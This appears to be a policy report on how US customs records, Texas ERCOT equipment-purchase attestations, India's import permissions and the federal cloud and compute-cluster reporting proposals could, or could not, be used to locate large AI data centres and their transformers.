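In February 2022 the Department of Energy published a supply-chain review of the grid, one of several that President Biden had ordered the year before. It dealt mainly with large power transformers and high-voltage direct-current equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department reported that year that Big River Steel in Arkansas could upgrade its plant to make transformer steel, which would have given the country a second producer. The department also suggested a "virtual reserve", in which the government would promise to buy transformers if orders fell below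 a set level, so that manufacturers could expand with less risk of idle factories.

The Congressional Research Service also cites a department assessment that American supply would be secure if domestic factories could meet at least half of the demand for large transformers. By the rough estimate above, domestic factories had almost enough capacity to do this in 2019, but customers bought transformers from abroad.

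In June 2022 President Biden determined that transformers and grid components were essential to national defence. He did so under section 303 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government pay for new production. Congress provided $500 million to use under the act that August, but the Congressional Research Service found no evidence that any of it went to transformers. Half went to electric heat pumps and the rest to the defence department.

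Trump signed a similar determination on 20 April 2026. It covers transformers, substations, high-voltage circuit breakers, protective relays, electrical core steel and the tools for making them, according to PRIA's *U.S. Grid Gear Gets Defense Boost Against Foreign Suppliers* (2026), a summary by a policy-tracking service. The Secretary of Energy may buy such equipment, promise to buy it, or help finance its production. Trump also waived several conditions that section 303 normally places on such spending. The determination could therefore produce detailed files on the factories that receive money, but it does not require private buyers to report what they order. That would need something like the separate survey power in section 705.

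Two months later, the Department of Energy cited the determination in *Energy Conservation Program* (2026), a request for information about smaller transformers. The department asked how its April 2024 efficiency standards for distribution transformers, which will apply from 2029, affect manufacturing capacity, the supply of materials and national security. Comments closed on 15 July. Walton (2026) reported in *DOE mulls changes to Biden-era transformer rule, raising utility concerns* that utility associations had supported the 2024 standards and opposed repealing them. A developer spreading a large campus over fifty small sites would buy distribution transformers, but the department asked about the market as a whole, and answering was voluntary.

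The Congressional Research Service says that public information on the size of the distribution transformer market is limited, and puts the number in service at between 60 million and 80 million. It estimates that the United States imports 25 to 30 per cent of its distribution transformers, mainly from Mexico, Canada and Taiwan, an estimate that comes from one firm in 2023. It still relies on the Commerce survey, whose data end in 2019, for the growth in core imports. It has more recent figures for prices, which rose by roughly 40 per cent after inflation between 2020 and 2024 for both distribution and large power transformers.

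### What a customs entry records

The importer or its broker must file a customs entry with Customs and Border Protection for every commercial shipment of transformers into the United States, whichever country it comes from. The entry gives the origin, quantity, value and ten-digit tariff code of the goods, and identifies the manufacturer, importer of record and ultimate consignee. For liquid-filled transformers, the tariff code depends on capacity, as a list in the 2020 Commerce study shows.

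| Tariff code in 2020 | Capacity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 8504.22.0040 | 650 kVA to 2.5 MVA | Transformer beside a data hall |
| 8504.22.0080 | 2.5 to 10 MVA | 5 MVA unit at a 6-megawatt site |
| 8504.23.0041 | 10 to 60 MVA | Substation for a factory |
| 8504.23.0045 | 60 to 100 MVA | The 100 MVA units for a 300-megawatt campus |
| 8504.23.0080 | Over 100 MVA | The 600 MVA unit planned for Ault, Colorado |

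A transformer of exactly 100 MVA counts as large in the Commerce findings but falls in the customs class below the top one. An analyst who searched only the top class would miss all five transformers for the example campus. The customs code doesn't include voltage either, so a main transformer for a data centre can share a code with a step-up unit for a solar farm.

The importer of record is legally responsible for the entry and for paying the duty. It may be the buyer, but it may also be a customs broker or a foreign manufacturer that has promised to deliver the transformer to the site with duty paid. The ultimate consignee sounds more promising, because Customs and Border Protection generally uses the term for the American party that bought the goods from the overseas seller. If there was no sale, it means the party to which the seller consigned the goods or, failing that, the owner of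 the premises where they will be delivered.

Suppose a South Korean manufacturer sells transformers to a construction contractor. The contractor installs them for a property developer, which leases the finished building to a cloud company. The contractor is the ultimate consignee because the overseas seller sold the transformers to it. The developer and the cloud company need not be named anywhere. If the manufacturer sells through its own American subsidiary, the consignee may be that subsidiary. The form has no field for the equipment's purpose.

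Only part of this information is public. The Census Bureau publishes monthly totals by tariff code, country and customs district, without company names. It also publishes imports by state of destination, in broader product groups. Sea carriers' manifests are public too and often name the shipper and consignee, though companies can ask Customs and Border Protection to withhold their names. Michael Mabee could therefore use shipping documents for his database of Chinese transformers. Manifests for trucks and trains are not public in the same way, so an outsider can learn much less about a transformer from Mexico than about one from South Korea.

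The full customs entry is confidential. Customs and Border Protection holds it, the Census Bureau receives the data for its statistics, and other agencies can get entry data for goods they regulate or for investigations. An Energy Department official without a regulatory or investigative role would probably see only the published totals.

Customs records still have wider coverage than the other federal procedures, because they include imported transformers of every size from every country. The two emergency orders single out particular countries, and CIP-013 leaves out most of the transformer. If the import share for large transformers is still near 80 per cent, customs records include most of the large transformers that American buyers receive. They miss most smaller transformers, because those are made in American factories.

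### RAND's proposal to screen import data

In October 2026, RAND researchers proposed a way for the Department of Energy to use the public part of these records, in response to its request for information on the 2026 order. *Response to Request for Information on Securing the United States Bulk-Power System* (Arciniegas Rueda, Patel and Andujar Lugo, 2026) analyses American imports of grid equipment from 2016 to 2025 for shifting import patterns, price spikes, shrinking supply and heavy reliance on a single foreign source. The department would run this screen first, then investigate the items it flagged.

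In the 2025 data, the screen flagged transmission equipment including large power transformers, conductors, support structures and voltage-stabilising equipment. It also flagged generation equipment, including turbines, battery systems and wind components. Reliance on one source was greatest for nuclear reactors, hydraulic turbines and production well equipment, where the top supplier accounted for more than 95 per cent of imports.

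Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues say the indicators help decide what deserves a closer look but do not confirm a shortage. That caution is sensible because each indicator can mislead. If buyers import ten 120 MVA transformers one year and ten 600 MVA transformers the next, the average price in the top tariff class will jump even if manufacturers have not raised their prices. A 95 per cent share may reflect only a handful of shipments. Import data also leave out American production, so the supply of a product can look dangerously concentrated even when most buyers get it from domestic manufacturers.

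A further difficulty for the 2026 order is that country of origin doesn't show who controls the manufacturer. A transformer from a Chinese-owned factory in a third country would count as that country's export, and a Chinese monitor inside a South Korean transformer would not appear separately. The screen is therefore better suited to finding supply risks than sabotage risks. The order makes the department responsible for both, so the screen is still a reasonable use of free data.

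An AI monitor could use the same method, but would need to compare transformer imports with the needs of known factories, utilities and data centres instead. A rise in imports would matter to the monitor only if it exceeded those needs, which are hard to estimate when utilities are replacing old equipment and several industries are expanding at once.

### Eight thousand transformers from China

Reports in 2026 said that American imports of high-power transformers from China had risen from under 1,500 in 2022 to over 8,000 in 2025. These figures depend on the definition of "high-power", so they may not show a sudden dependence on Chinese equipment for AI.

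The 8,000 units can't all be large power transformers. At 100 MVA each, their combined capacity would be 800,000 MVA, about as much as the whole country draws at its summer peak, so most must be far smaller. Such counts rise quickly as the size threshold falls. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association told the Commerce Department that the United States imported 15.5 million transformers rated above 1 kVA in 2019.

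A count of units is also a poor measure of capacity. Eighty transformers of 5 MVA can carry as much power as four of 100 MVA, but they count as twenty times as many units. Interpreting the rise in imports from China would require the tariff codes behind it and preferably the capacity in each class. If most of the transformers serve local distribution, the 2026 order doesn't cover most of them.

Import counts can't show how many transformers went to data centres, because even the confidential customs entry doesn't record how a transformer will be used. An estimate would have to draw on manufacturers' order books or buyers' own accounts.

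### Looking for one campus in the import data

The five transformers for the 300-megawatt campus would be hard to detect in national import totals. They would cost about $15 million if each were priced like the Chinese transformer that WAPA agreed to buy for nearly $3 million. In its comments on the Commerce investigation, the European Union said that it exported $540 million of transformers and related steel products to the United States in 2019, a fifth of American imports of these goods. That implies total imports of about $2.7 billion, of which the five transformers would be just over half of one per cent.

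A data centre's transformers might stand out in trade data narrowed by size, country of origin, port and month. For example, five transformers between 60 and 100 MVA, imported from South Korea through one port in the same month, could cause a visible increase in the public figures. An analyst who already suspected a particular site could check whether the increase fitted its construction schedule. Without a suspected site, the analyst would have a port, a month and a size class, and a utility's replacement order could have caused the same increase.

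An official with access to the full entries could also see the importer and the consignee. If a technology company bought the transformers directly from the overseas manufacturer, its name might be enough, but if a contractor bought them, the official would have to ask it where they went.

Customs records would give less warning of a new data centre than transformer lead times suggest. A developer may order large transformers two and a half years before delivery, but the customs entry comes only when they reach the United States. By then the site's foundations, and perhaps its buildings, would be visible from the air. The order would be in the manufacturer's files, which Commerce could demand under section 705 but has no standing programme to collect.

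## Texas and India: two systems that record individual purchases

Texas has the kind of standing programme that Commerce lacks. Since 2024, power companies there have had to report some purchases of Chinese and other foreign grid equipment, including transformers, to the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid and the wholesale electricity market for most of the state. India's Ministry of Power went further in July 2020 by requiring advance government permission for some imports.

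### A land purchase near an air base

Sun Guangxin, a Chinese billionaire, bought about 140,000 acres of south-west Texas, and one of his companies planned a wind farm there. The land was near Laughlin Air Force Base, which trains pilots. Critics worried about surveillance of the base and about connecting a Chinese-owned power plant to the state's grid. According to Hyatt's *Why a Chinese Billionaire Bought 140,000 Acres of Land in Texas*, Governor Greg Abbott held a signing ceremony on 7 June 2021 for the Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act, which he said was, as far as he knew, the first state law of its kind.

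As passed, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2116* forbids a business to make an agreement that gives certain companies direct or remote access to, or control of, critical infrastructure, including the electric grid. It covers companies that have their headquarters in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or are owned or controlled by those countries' citizens or governments. The governor can add countries. A business breaks the law only if it knows that the company is one of these. The act doesn't stop anyone from buying land or Chinese transformers, and a business may still give a supplier access for warranty and support. A Chinese manufacturer can therefore go on logging in to equipment it has sold, if the owner allows it for those purposes.

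The 2021 act did not require any reports. According to an analysis for the Texas Legislature, the act also gave no agency new power to make rules, so nobody had to file anything to show compliance.

Senate Bill 2013 changed this in 2023 by adding section 39.360 to the state's Utilities Code. Under the original wording, reproduced in Public.Law's *Tex. Utils. Code Section 39.360*, any business operating in ERCOT's region had to report each purchase of critical grid equipment or services from a company in the forbidden category. With each report, the business had to attest that the purchase would not give the seller access to or control of the equipment, apart from warranty and support. The phrase "operating in the power region" could have been read to include a large data centre. A 2025 amendment ruled out that reading by limiting the duty to businesses that operate "as a market participant".

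The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved ERCOT's detailed reporting rules on 11 April 2024, according to Barber's *Implementation of Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act Requirements*.

### Which purchases companies report

Market participants are companies registered with ERCOT, including power-station owners, transmission and distribution utilities, electricity retailers, and firms that schedule or trade power. A data centre that only buys electricity is a customer and doesn't register, so it doesn't have to report its purchases.

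A registered company reports only critical electric grid equipment, which ERCOT's *Section 2* (2024) defines with three tests. The equipment must be reachable over a network. As installed, it must allow someone to control, or gain remote access to, the grid's infrastructure or ERCOT's own computer systems. Finally, its loss or misuse would have to harm the grid's reliable operation within 15 minutes. The third test resembles the one NERC uses in CIP-013, but ERCOT's definition does not exempt low-impact substations.

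Whether a utility has to report buying a transformer doesn't depend on the transformer's size or price. A 600 MVA transformer with no networked electronics fails the first test, so a utility could buy one from China without reporting it. If the transformer came with a networked controller that adjusts its voltage, the utility might have to report it.

Some customers do register, because ERCOT pays them to cut their demand when instructed. For these "Load Resources", the definition covers only equipment that exchanges data and instructions with ERCOT. A data centre in such a programme would report a Chinese communications gateway, but not the five large transformers that supply the campus.

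ERCOT's *Section 16* (2026), the registration chapter of its rules, also covers equipment bought through a middleman. A company that buys a Chinese inverter from an American distributor has to report it. If a South Korean transformer meets the definition and contains a networked Chinese part, the buyer has to report the part, its country of origin and, if known, its maker. Industry commenters had asked ERCOT to cover only direct purchases (ERCOT, *NPRR Comments*, 2023).

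ERCOT kept indirect purchases in the reporting requirement but limited how much a buyer must investigate. A buyer must report what it knows and what it could have learned by reasonable inquiry into "clearly evident, non-obscure information". If the seller promises in the contract that the equipment does not come from a listed company, the buyer can rely on that promise unless something obvious suggests otherwise. This is a fair answer to manufacturers who say they cannot trace every component, but a well-hidden Chinese part can stay out of the records without the buyer breaking any rule.

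The report itself is a short form. ERCOT's *Section 23 Form S* (2024) asks for the buyer's legal name, address and business identification number, and then for the following details of each purchase:

- a description of the equipment or service
- the listed company that sold it and its country
- the date of purchase
- a general description of how it relates to the operation of the grid
- the measures taken to keep the seller from gaining access or control

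The form has no field for the site, the quantity, the capacity or the customer who will use the power. An applicant might mention a substation in the general description, but doesn't have to. The buyer's name is often enough to locate a solar or battery project, because developers commonly set up a separate company for each one and ERCOT knows where its registered power plants are. But when the buyer is a utility with hundreds of substations, its name is very little help in finding where one transformer went.

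Companies have 180 days from the date of purchase to file with ERCOT. Buying, leasing and receiving equipment all count, but the rules don't say which date applies when a company orders a transformer in 2026 and receives it in 2028. If the company counts from the order, ERCOT would learn of the transformer about two years before it arrived, far sooner than customs officials would. If it counts from delivery, ERCOT might not learn of the transformer until six months after it arrived.

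### What ERCOT has received

By 24 July 2026 ERCOT had received 2,088 attestations about purchases. Its general counsel told a Texas House committee that month that 261 companies had reported equipment from a listed company and 1,827 had reported none (Seely (2026), in *Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act (LSIPA)*). China accounted for 99 per cent of the reported equipment and Russia for the rest. Companies don't report purchases from South Korea, Germany or Mexico, so these figures don't show China's share of all the equipment Texas buys.

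Of the 261 companies, 217 had registered as owners of generation, storage or similar resources, and only five as transmission or distribution utilities. Another 27 held several kinds of registration. Batteries and inverters topped the list of equipment, and transformers came third. ERCOT did not say how many transformers there were, and the form does not collect quantities. The results are consistent with a programme that mostly covers solar and battery projects.

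Nobody reported buying a grid service from a listed company, which is surprising because 261 companies had bought equipment, much of it dependent on software. One explanation is that ERCOT's definition of a service excludes access for warranty and support, which may include most of the remote maintenance that Chinese manufacturers do.

Of the 1,704 companies that had to file by 28 October 2024, 625 did so on time, 953 were late and 126 did not respond. ERCOT ended the registrations of 44 of these 126, and another 73 left or lost their registration for other reasons, leaving nine unresolved cases. Seely had also counted nine in a presentation of the same title to the Senate in April 2026, so ERCOT and the commission had apparently made no further progress on them by July, 21 months after the deadline.

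Each week ERCOT samples registered companies and those applying to connect. It buys a report on each from Dun & Bradstreet, a business-data firm, and compares the ownership details with what the company has attested. If they differ, ERCOT asks questions, and it can refer the case to the commission or the attorney general. It can also end the company's registration, which it has done once for non-compliance. This check could well expose an undisclosed Chinese parent company, but it is much less likely to expose an unreported transformer, because an ownership report doesn't list what a company has bought. Seely told both committees that ERCOT was still developing a fuller check on purchases.

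The Texas Legislature increased the penalties from September 2025. A company can now be fined up to $1 million for each violation in which it withholds required information or knowingly submits false information. ERCOT may now ask for further information to confirm a report, and the attorney general may investigate its accuracy at ERCOT's request. Losing its registration could be worse for a power-station owner than the fine, because it could no longer take part in the market.

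In *Equipment Restrictions In ERCOT*, Gamache, Edney and colleagues (2025) warned developers that they risked violating Texas law by using Chinese equipment in projects connected to the grid. The law does not ban all such purchases, and 261 companies have reported them to ERCOT and attested that the sellers would have no unauthorised access. ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2024) likewise describes the aim as keeping certain countries from gaining access or control.

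A ban is possible, however. Treon reports in *Texas Senators Examine Foreign-Linked Risks to Grid Supply Chain* that senators signalled at the April hearing that they might consider tougher oversight. ERCOT has suggested that lawmakers consider banning purchases from companies on the US Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies and on the state's own list of prohibited technologies. A ban might make the grid safer, but it would also shrink the record, because companies would have fewer purchases to report.

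Unlike its April list, ERCOT's July list included the question of whether large computational loads should come under the Lone Star Act. The legislature next meets in regular session in January 2027.

### What a large data centre must disclose

Data centres already have to give Texas information under a separate law, Senate Bill 6 of 2025. The law covers customers who ask for a new or larger grid connection if the total load at the site would exceed 75 MW, and the commission may lower that threshold. The commission proposed a detailed rule in March 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026).

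A customer above the threshold has to put up $100,000 for studies of the connection and disclose whether it controls the site, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. The customer must also disclose whether it is pursuing a similar project elsewhere in Texas that might replace this one. These requirements are meant to separate serious projects from speculative ones.

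The question about similar projects is of limited use for tracking AI clusters because it covers another request only if its approval would lead the customer to change, delay or withdraw the first. A company that builds two 150 MW sites and links them into one cluster could truthfully answer no, because it intends to finish both. A company could also avoid the law altogether by building five sites of 60 MW each.

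The disclosure about backup power is a better clue to computing than the order for the main transformers, though it isn't proof. A customer has to report on-site generators that can serve at least half its demand. Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads* specifies that these are generators that cannot export power to the grid. A 300 MW campus would reach the threshold with fifty 3 MW diesel generators. Data centres usually install enough backup to carry the whole site, while a steelworks would rarely pay to back up half its furnaces.

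These disclosures go to the utility that will make the connection, but ERCOT also studies the projects. Utility Dive reported in June 2026 that ERCOT would assess projects of 75 MW or more in batches, to see their combined effect on the grid. To do that, it needs to know each project's size and location. It also needs to know which projects are data centres, because ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) sets out how "Large Computational Loads" must behave when the grid's voltage or frequency is disturbed. None of this requires the developer to name the company that will rent the computers.

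Texas law does have one register based on what computers are used for. Since 2023, it has directed the commission to register cryptocurrency mines that need more than 75 MW and can interrupt their load. The operator must register within one business day of its electricity agreement starting, and give the mine's location and expected demand for the next five years. The commission may share this information with ERCOT. The statute defines a mine as a facility whose equipment adds virtual-currency transactions to a distributed ledger, the shared record behind a currency such as Bitcoin.

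The same approach could work for AI training, since the operator has to state what its computers do. But the statute doesn't say whether an operator must update the register if that use changes. Core Scientific, an American cryptocurrency mining company, has already converted mines to host AI chips.

### Matching purchases with connection requests

ERCOT therefore has reports on some transformer purchases and data on most large sites that want to connect to the grid. Matching the two would be technically easy if the same company appeared in both. ERCOT could compare company names and use the ownership reports it buys from Dun & Bradstreet to link subsidiaries of the same parent. It is already replacing emailed filings with an online portal that will also accept the purchase form, according to its *PUCT Report* (2026).

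The two sets of records rarely cover the same equipment. For the 300 MW campus with five large transformers, the result depends on who buys the transformers and where they come from.

| Purchase | Report to ERCOT | Match with the campus |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, not registered with ERCOT, buys Chinese transformers | None | None |
| A utility buys networked Chinese transformers | Probably, in the utility's name | Only if the utility mentions the site |
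| The developer's registered power company buys networked Chinese transformers for a plant on the campus | Probably, in the power company's name | Possible through shared ownership |
| Any of them buys South Korean transformers with no parts from listed countries | None | None |

The third case is the most promising, because many developers want their own power plants or batteries, and ERCOT would see the owner as both a generator and a large load. Even so, the purchase report would not reveal a new site, because ERCOT would already know about the campus from its connection request. The report would add only the make of some equipment and perhaps the date of the order.

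Extending the Lone Star Act to large computational loads would bring developers into the first row, but only if lawmakers also addressed the definition of reportable equipment. If ERCOT treated data centres as it treats Load Resources, developers would report communications equipment but not transformers. Under the general definition, they would report networked transformers from the listed countries but not those from other countries.

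Confidentiality rules also make the results harder to share. ERCOT's rules treat a purchase attestation as protected information, so ERCOT must notify the company before giving one to the attorney general. It has asked lawmakers to consider removing that step. The 2025 amendment lets ERCOT pass relevant information to the attorney general and the commission, but it doesn't mention any agency that might want the data for monitoring AI.

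### India's permission for each import

India's Ministry of Power issued its order on 2 July 2020, two months after the American order and less than three weeks after a deadly clash between Indian and Chinese soldiers on the countries' disputed border. The ministry said it feared that imported power equipment could contain hidden malicious software.

The order had two main requirements. Laboratories designated by the ministry had to test all imported equipment, components and parts for the power system, whatever their country of origin, for malicious software and for compliance with Indian standards. Importers also needed the government's prior permission to import anything from a "prior reference" country, or from a company under such a country's control. The order did not name these countries, but China was clearly the main target. The ministry had to approve the testing protocol for equipment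 imported with this permission, and it later issued further testing protocols. These were the terms in 2020, and they may have changed by late 2026.

The testing requirement covered a wider range of transformers than anything in Texas, since it applied to German and South Korean transformers as well as Chinese ones. However, a laboratory can test a controller much more easily than a transformer weighing several hundred tonnes, so a test file might describe the electronics but contain little about the transformer itself.

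The order applied to equipment for the power system, so an importer had to know roughly what a product was for, but the order did not itself require the importer to name the project, site or final customer. An official deciding on a Chinese transformer would have had good reason to ask where it was going. The order also covered components imported for use in manufacturing, and their destination would have been harder to give. An Indian factory importing Chinese controllers might not yet have sold the transformers they would go into, so its application could accurately name the factory as the buyer and leave the eventual site blank.

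India requires permission for each covered purchase and Texas requires each one to be reported, so both systems create a record even when the government has no objection. Under the American emergency orders, which allow purchases to be prohibited, a purchase that the Secretary of Energy never considers may leave no record.

Prior permission also gives the government more control over the quality of the record. An Indian official could hold up the import by refusing to decide until the importer supplied the missing details. ERCOT receives its reports after the purchase and has to follow up with companies that file late or not at all. However, prior permission adds to the already long wait for a large transformer. A reporting duty like the one in Texas avoids that delay, and adding a site field to its form would create very little work for a buyer.

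## When security powers were turned to AI reporting

The Texas and Indian records describe equipment and its origin. Since 2021 the US government has twice tried to learn about the computing itself, by asking who rents large amounts of it and who builds it. Both times it used a power that Congress had granted for another purpose. Turning a grid-security review into a record of AI sites would require repurposing a power in much the same way.

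### An order about foreign hackers

Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office that term. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers for their attacks and moving to new ones before investigators could get the records. The order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules that would make cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers and keep records about them. Robert O'Brien (2021), then the national security adviser, said the order closed a long-standing loophole.

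The order covers infrastructure as a service, in which a customer rents processing power, storage or networks and runs its own software on them. AI developers rent chips this way too, but the order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), doesn't mention AI. The order relies on IEEPA and on an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama declared in April 2015. Two days after the signing, the law firm Wiley warned in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021) that the order could expand the government's ability to track users of internet services.

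Commerce missed the deadline. It asked for preliminary comments in September 2021 but had not proposed a rule when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of that order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also required Commerce to make cloud companies report any foreign customer who used their service to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce also had to make these companies ensure that their foreign resellers checked customers' identities.

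### What cloud companies would report

Commerce combined the two tasks in a proposed rule of 29 January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require a cloud company to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, and the internet addresses from which the customer used the account. The company would have to verify only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, meaning individuals who own at least 25 per cent of a customer or exercise substantial control over it. It would keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

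The company would have to report a foreign customer's large training run within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. The report would give the customer's name and ultimate owners, the estimated number of calculations, the start and finish dates, and the type of AI chip. The proposal counts deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so a company could not avoid reporting by choosing not to find out. This is stricter than the Texas rule, which usually lets a buyer rely on the seller's promise about where equipment came from.

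Under the proposal, foreign resellers would also report their customers' training runs to the American cloud company, which would pass the reports to Commerce. A customs entry, by contrast, may name only the first American buyer of a transformer.

In one of the proposal's worked examples, which resembles a leased data centre, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer on computers in a building that a third company owns. The American company has to report the training run, so Commerce would learn the end user and the purpose, which rarely appear in a transformer order. But the report need not give the building's location or name its owner, who may well have bought the transformers. The only locations it must include are the customer's addresses and the places from which the customer requested the training. The bureau could ask for the building's location in a follow-up.

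The reports would also leave out most American AI development. If an American developer rented the whole 300-megawatt campus, the cloud company would hold the developer's details but would not report the training run. It would not report models it trained for itself either.

### The objections to customer checks

The department received 21 comments in the 2021 round. Some commenters expected the rule to fail because skilled hackers know how to evade identity checks. Evasion is a serious problem for small accounts, which a hacker can open with a stolen credit card. It is less of a problem for large training runs, where the customer has to negotiate for thousands of chips and probably pay at least tens of millions of dollars. A shell company could still hide the real customer's identity.

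Most commenters expected the rule to burden cloud companies. The bureau estimated that it would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms, a wide range because the bureau did not know how many telecommunications resellers also resell cloud services. The estimated yearly cost of checking new accounts therefore ranges from about $78,000 to $71.5 million. Commenters also raised European privacy law, and some predicted that foreign customers would switch to non-American providers if Commerce used its power under the order to restrict accounts.

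Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* also criticised the scope of the AI provisions, warning that the definition of a covered model could include every sufficiently large model, even if nobody intended it for hacking. The proposal left the technical criteria for Commerce to publish later, so a cloud company couldn't tell from the text which contracts it would have to report.

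No final rule appears to have come out by early December 2026, almost six years after the first order, so cloud companies have no duty under such a rule to identify customers or report training runs.

### Reporting clusters under a defence law

Section 4.2 of the 2023 order also imposed a broader duty on American companies, even those with no foreign customers. Commerce was to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models" (large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security) and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. Reports on clusters had to include each cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

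The order set thresholds for Commerce to use until it wrote its own:

| Subject of the report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| General AI model | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ calculations in training |
| Computing cluster | 10²⁰ calculations a second at theoretical full speed, in one data centre, with links of over 100 gigabits a second |

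A cluster at the threshold would need about twelve days at full speed to perform 10²⁶ calculations. Training is slower in practice, so a month is more realistic.

An Nvidia H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second at a precision commonly used for training, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. At 1.2 kilowatts each, they would draw 120 megawatts. The 300-megawatt campus, with room for 250,000 H100s, would qualify. If Commerce counted lower-precision calculations, which the H100 does twice as fast, 50,000 chips drawing 60 megawatts would be enough. Newer chips would reach the threshold with less power, so Commerce would have to keep raising it to avoid covering smaller and smaller sites.

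This duty was based on the Defense Production Act, which Commerce had used in 2020 to survey transformer makers. On 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, Commerce sent out a mandatory survey without waiting for a rule. The survey went to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use models. A company that owned a large cluster but only rented it out might not have received the survey.

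### Quarterly notices

The bureau proposed a permanent version in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have to email the bureau each quarter if it had carried out a training run above 10²⁶ calculations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. A company that dropped below the thresholds would still have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

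The six-month window would give less warning than a transformer order, but a cluster notice would be far more specific, because it would come from the company acquiring the computers.

The proposal raised the minimum speed of the cluster's links to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre. Each site of the campus split into fifty would hold 5,000 H100s, a twentieth of the threshold at ordinary training precision. But if fast enough links joined the sites, the owner might have had to report all fifty as one cluster. The rule's text still required "data center networking", however, and a company could have argued that this excludes cables between cities.

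The text was also vague about what the bureau would ask. It listed training activities, protection of the finished model, safety tests and other risks. It did not list a cluster's location or computing power, although Biden's order required both. The bureau could add questions, so it would probably have asked about both.

The bureau expected the rule to apply to at most 15 companies and take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is more than 300 hours each, compared with ten hours for a transformer maker's answers in 2020. All the companies were well-resourced, and the act's confidentiality rules would have protected what they submitted.

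### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

Critics in Congress and the technology industry argued that the act, a law about defence supplies, did not allow a president to supervise a commercial technology.

The bureau's answer begins with section 705, which lets the president demand information needed to administer the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The bureau argued that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, and would need the most capable models to keep up with foreign competitors. It said the government therefore had to know how many companies could build such models, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defence work.

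This reasoning supports some questions better than others. A count of large clusters resembles a count of transformer factories, since both measure what an industry can produce. Safety-test results are harder to justify as a measure of industrial capacity, although the bureau had a reasonable argument that the military needs reliable products. Quarterly notices with no end date also look more like regulation than a study. The act gives the president wide discretion, so the cluster questions might well have survived in court, but no court appears to have ruled on them.

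### The revocation and what remains

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The bureau had closed comments on its cluster proposal three months earlier and had not issued a final rule. Without the order, Commerce was no longer instructed to collect the reports, and companies no longer had to send them.

The revocation also removed the instruction to collect reports on foreign customers' training runs. Trump's own order on customer identification remained in place. In a notice of 27 March 2025 on the cyber emergency, the Trump administration (2025) listed both that order and the relevant part of Biden's order among the steps that presidents had taken. The list is best read as a history of the emergency, since Trump had already revoked Biden's order. If the emergency is still in force, Commerce could still finish the customer checks, but it would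 need a new basis for the AI reports.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no general federal duty to report an AI cluster. NERC's proposed register of computing sites would come closest if FERC approves it, but the register is meant to keep the grid stable.

The federal government may still learn about a cluster when its developer seeks federal money or permits. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) describes a July 2025 order that offers loans, grants and tax incentives to qualifying projects, including data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. Under the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, a federal official may also designate a qualifying project as a "transparency project", which puts its permitting timetable on a public website. The designation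 is optional. A developer who builds on private land without federal money or permits would have no reason to appear in the funding or permitting records.

### The foreign party in each transaction

The cloud order and the 2026 grid order both rely on IEEPA, which requires a foreign interest. In the cloud proposal the foreign party is the customer, whom an AI monitor would want to identify, while in a transformer purchase it is usually the manufacturer. Using IEEPA for cloud contracts therefore produces a much more useful record for AI monitoring than using it for transformer purchases.

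The cluster proposal did not need a foreign party at all. For a leased campus, the two proposals would have produced different reports:

| Company | Cloud proposal | Cluster proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Property developer that owns the building and transformers | No report | No report |
| Cloud company that owns the chips | Reports foreign customers' large training runs | Reports the cluster |
| American AI developer that rents the chips | No report | Reports its own large training runs |
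| Foreign AI developer with no American presence | Named in the cloud company's report | No report |

Neither proposal would have required the property developer to report, and the developer is the company most likely to appear on a transformer order. An official would have needed the site's address or the lease to connect the order with the cluster.

The customer-identification order has lasted because it concerns foreign hackers, whom presidents of both parties have treated as an emergency threat. The Biden administration worked on the rule Trump had ordered, and Trump kept the order when he returned to office. Cluster reporting was more vulnerable because the continuing duty to report came from a single order, which the next president opposed. A final rule might have lasted longer, since Commerce would probably have had to seek public comment again to repeal it.

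But only the survey scheme, the more fragile of the two, collected information. Commerce issued a mandatory survey in less than three months, while the cloud rule has not bound anyone in almost six years. The survey power also outlived the revocation, because it comes from the act and an earlier presidential delegation. Commerce could survey cluster owners again without a new AI order, as long as Congress keeps extending section 705, which has an expiry date.

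### For and against borrowing a power

The main argument for reusing a security power is speed. Congress could take years to pass a new law on AI reporting, and companies can plan, build and fill a data centre in that time. An existing power already has penalties, confidentiality rules and officials who know how to run a survey. Asking for information also interferes with a business much less than blocking a purchase, and the answers could help Congress decide whether a permanent law is necessary.

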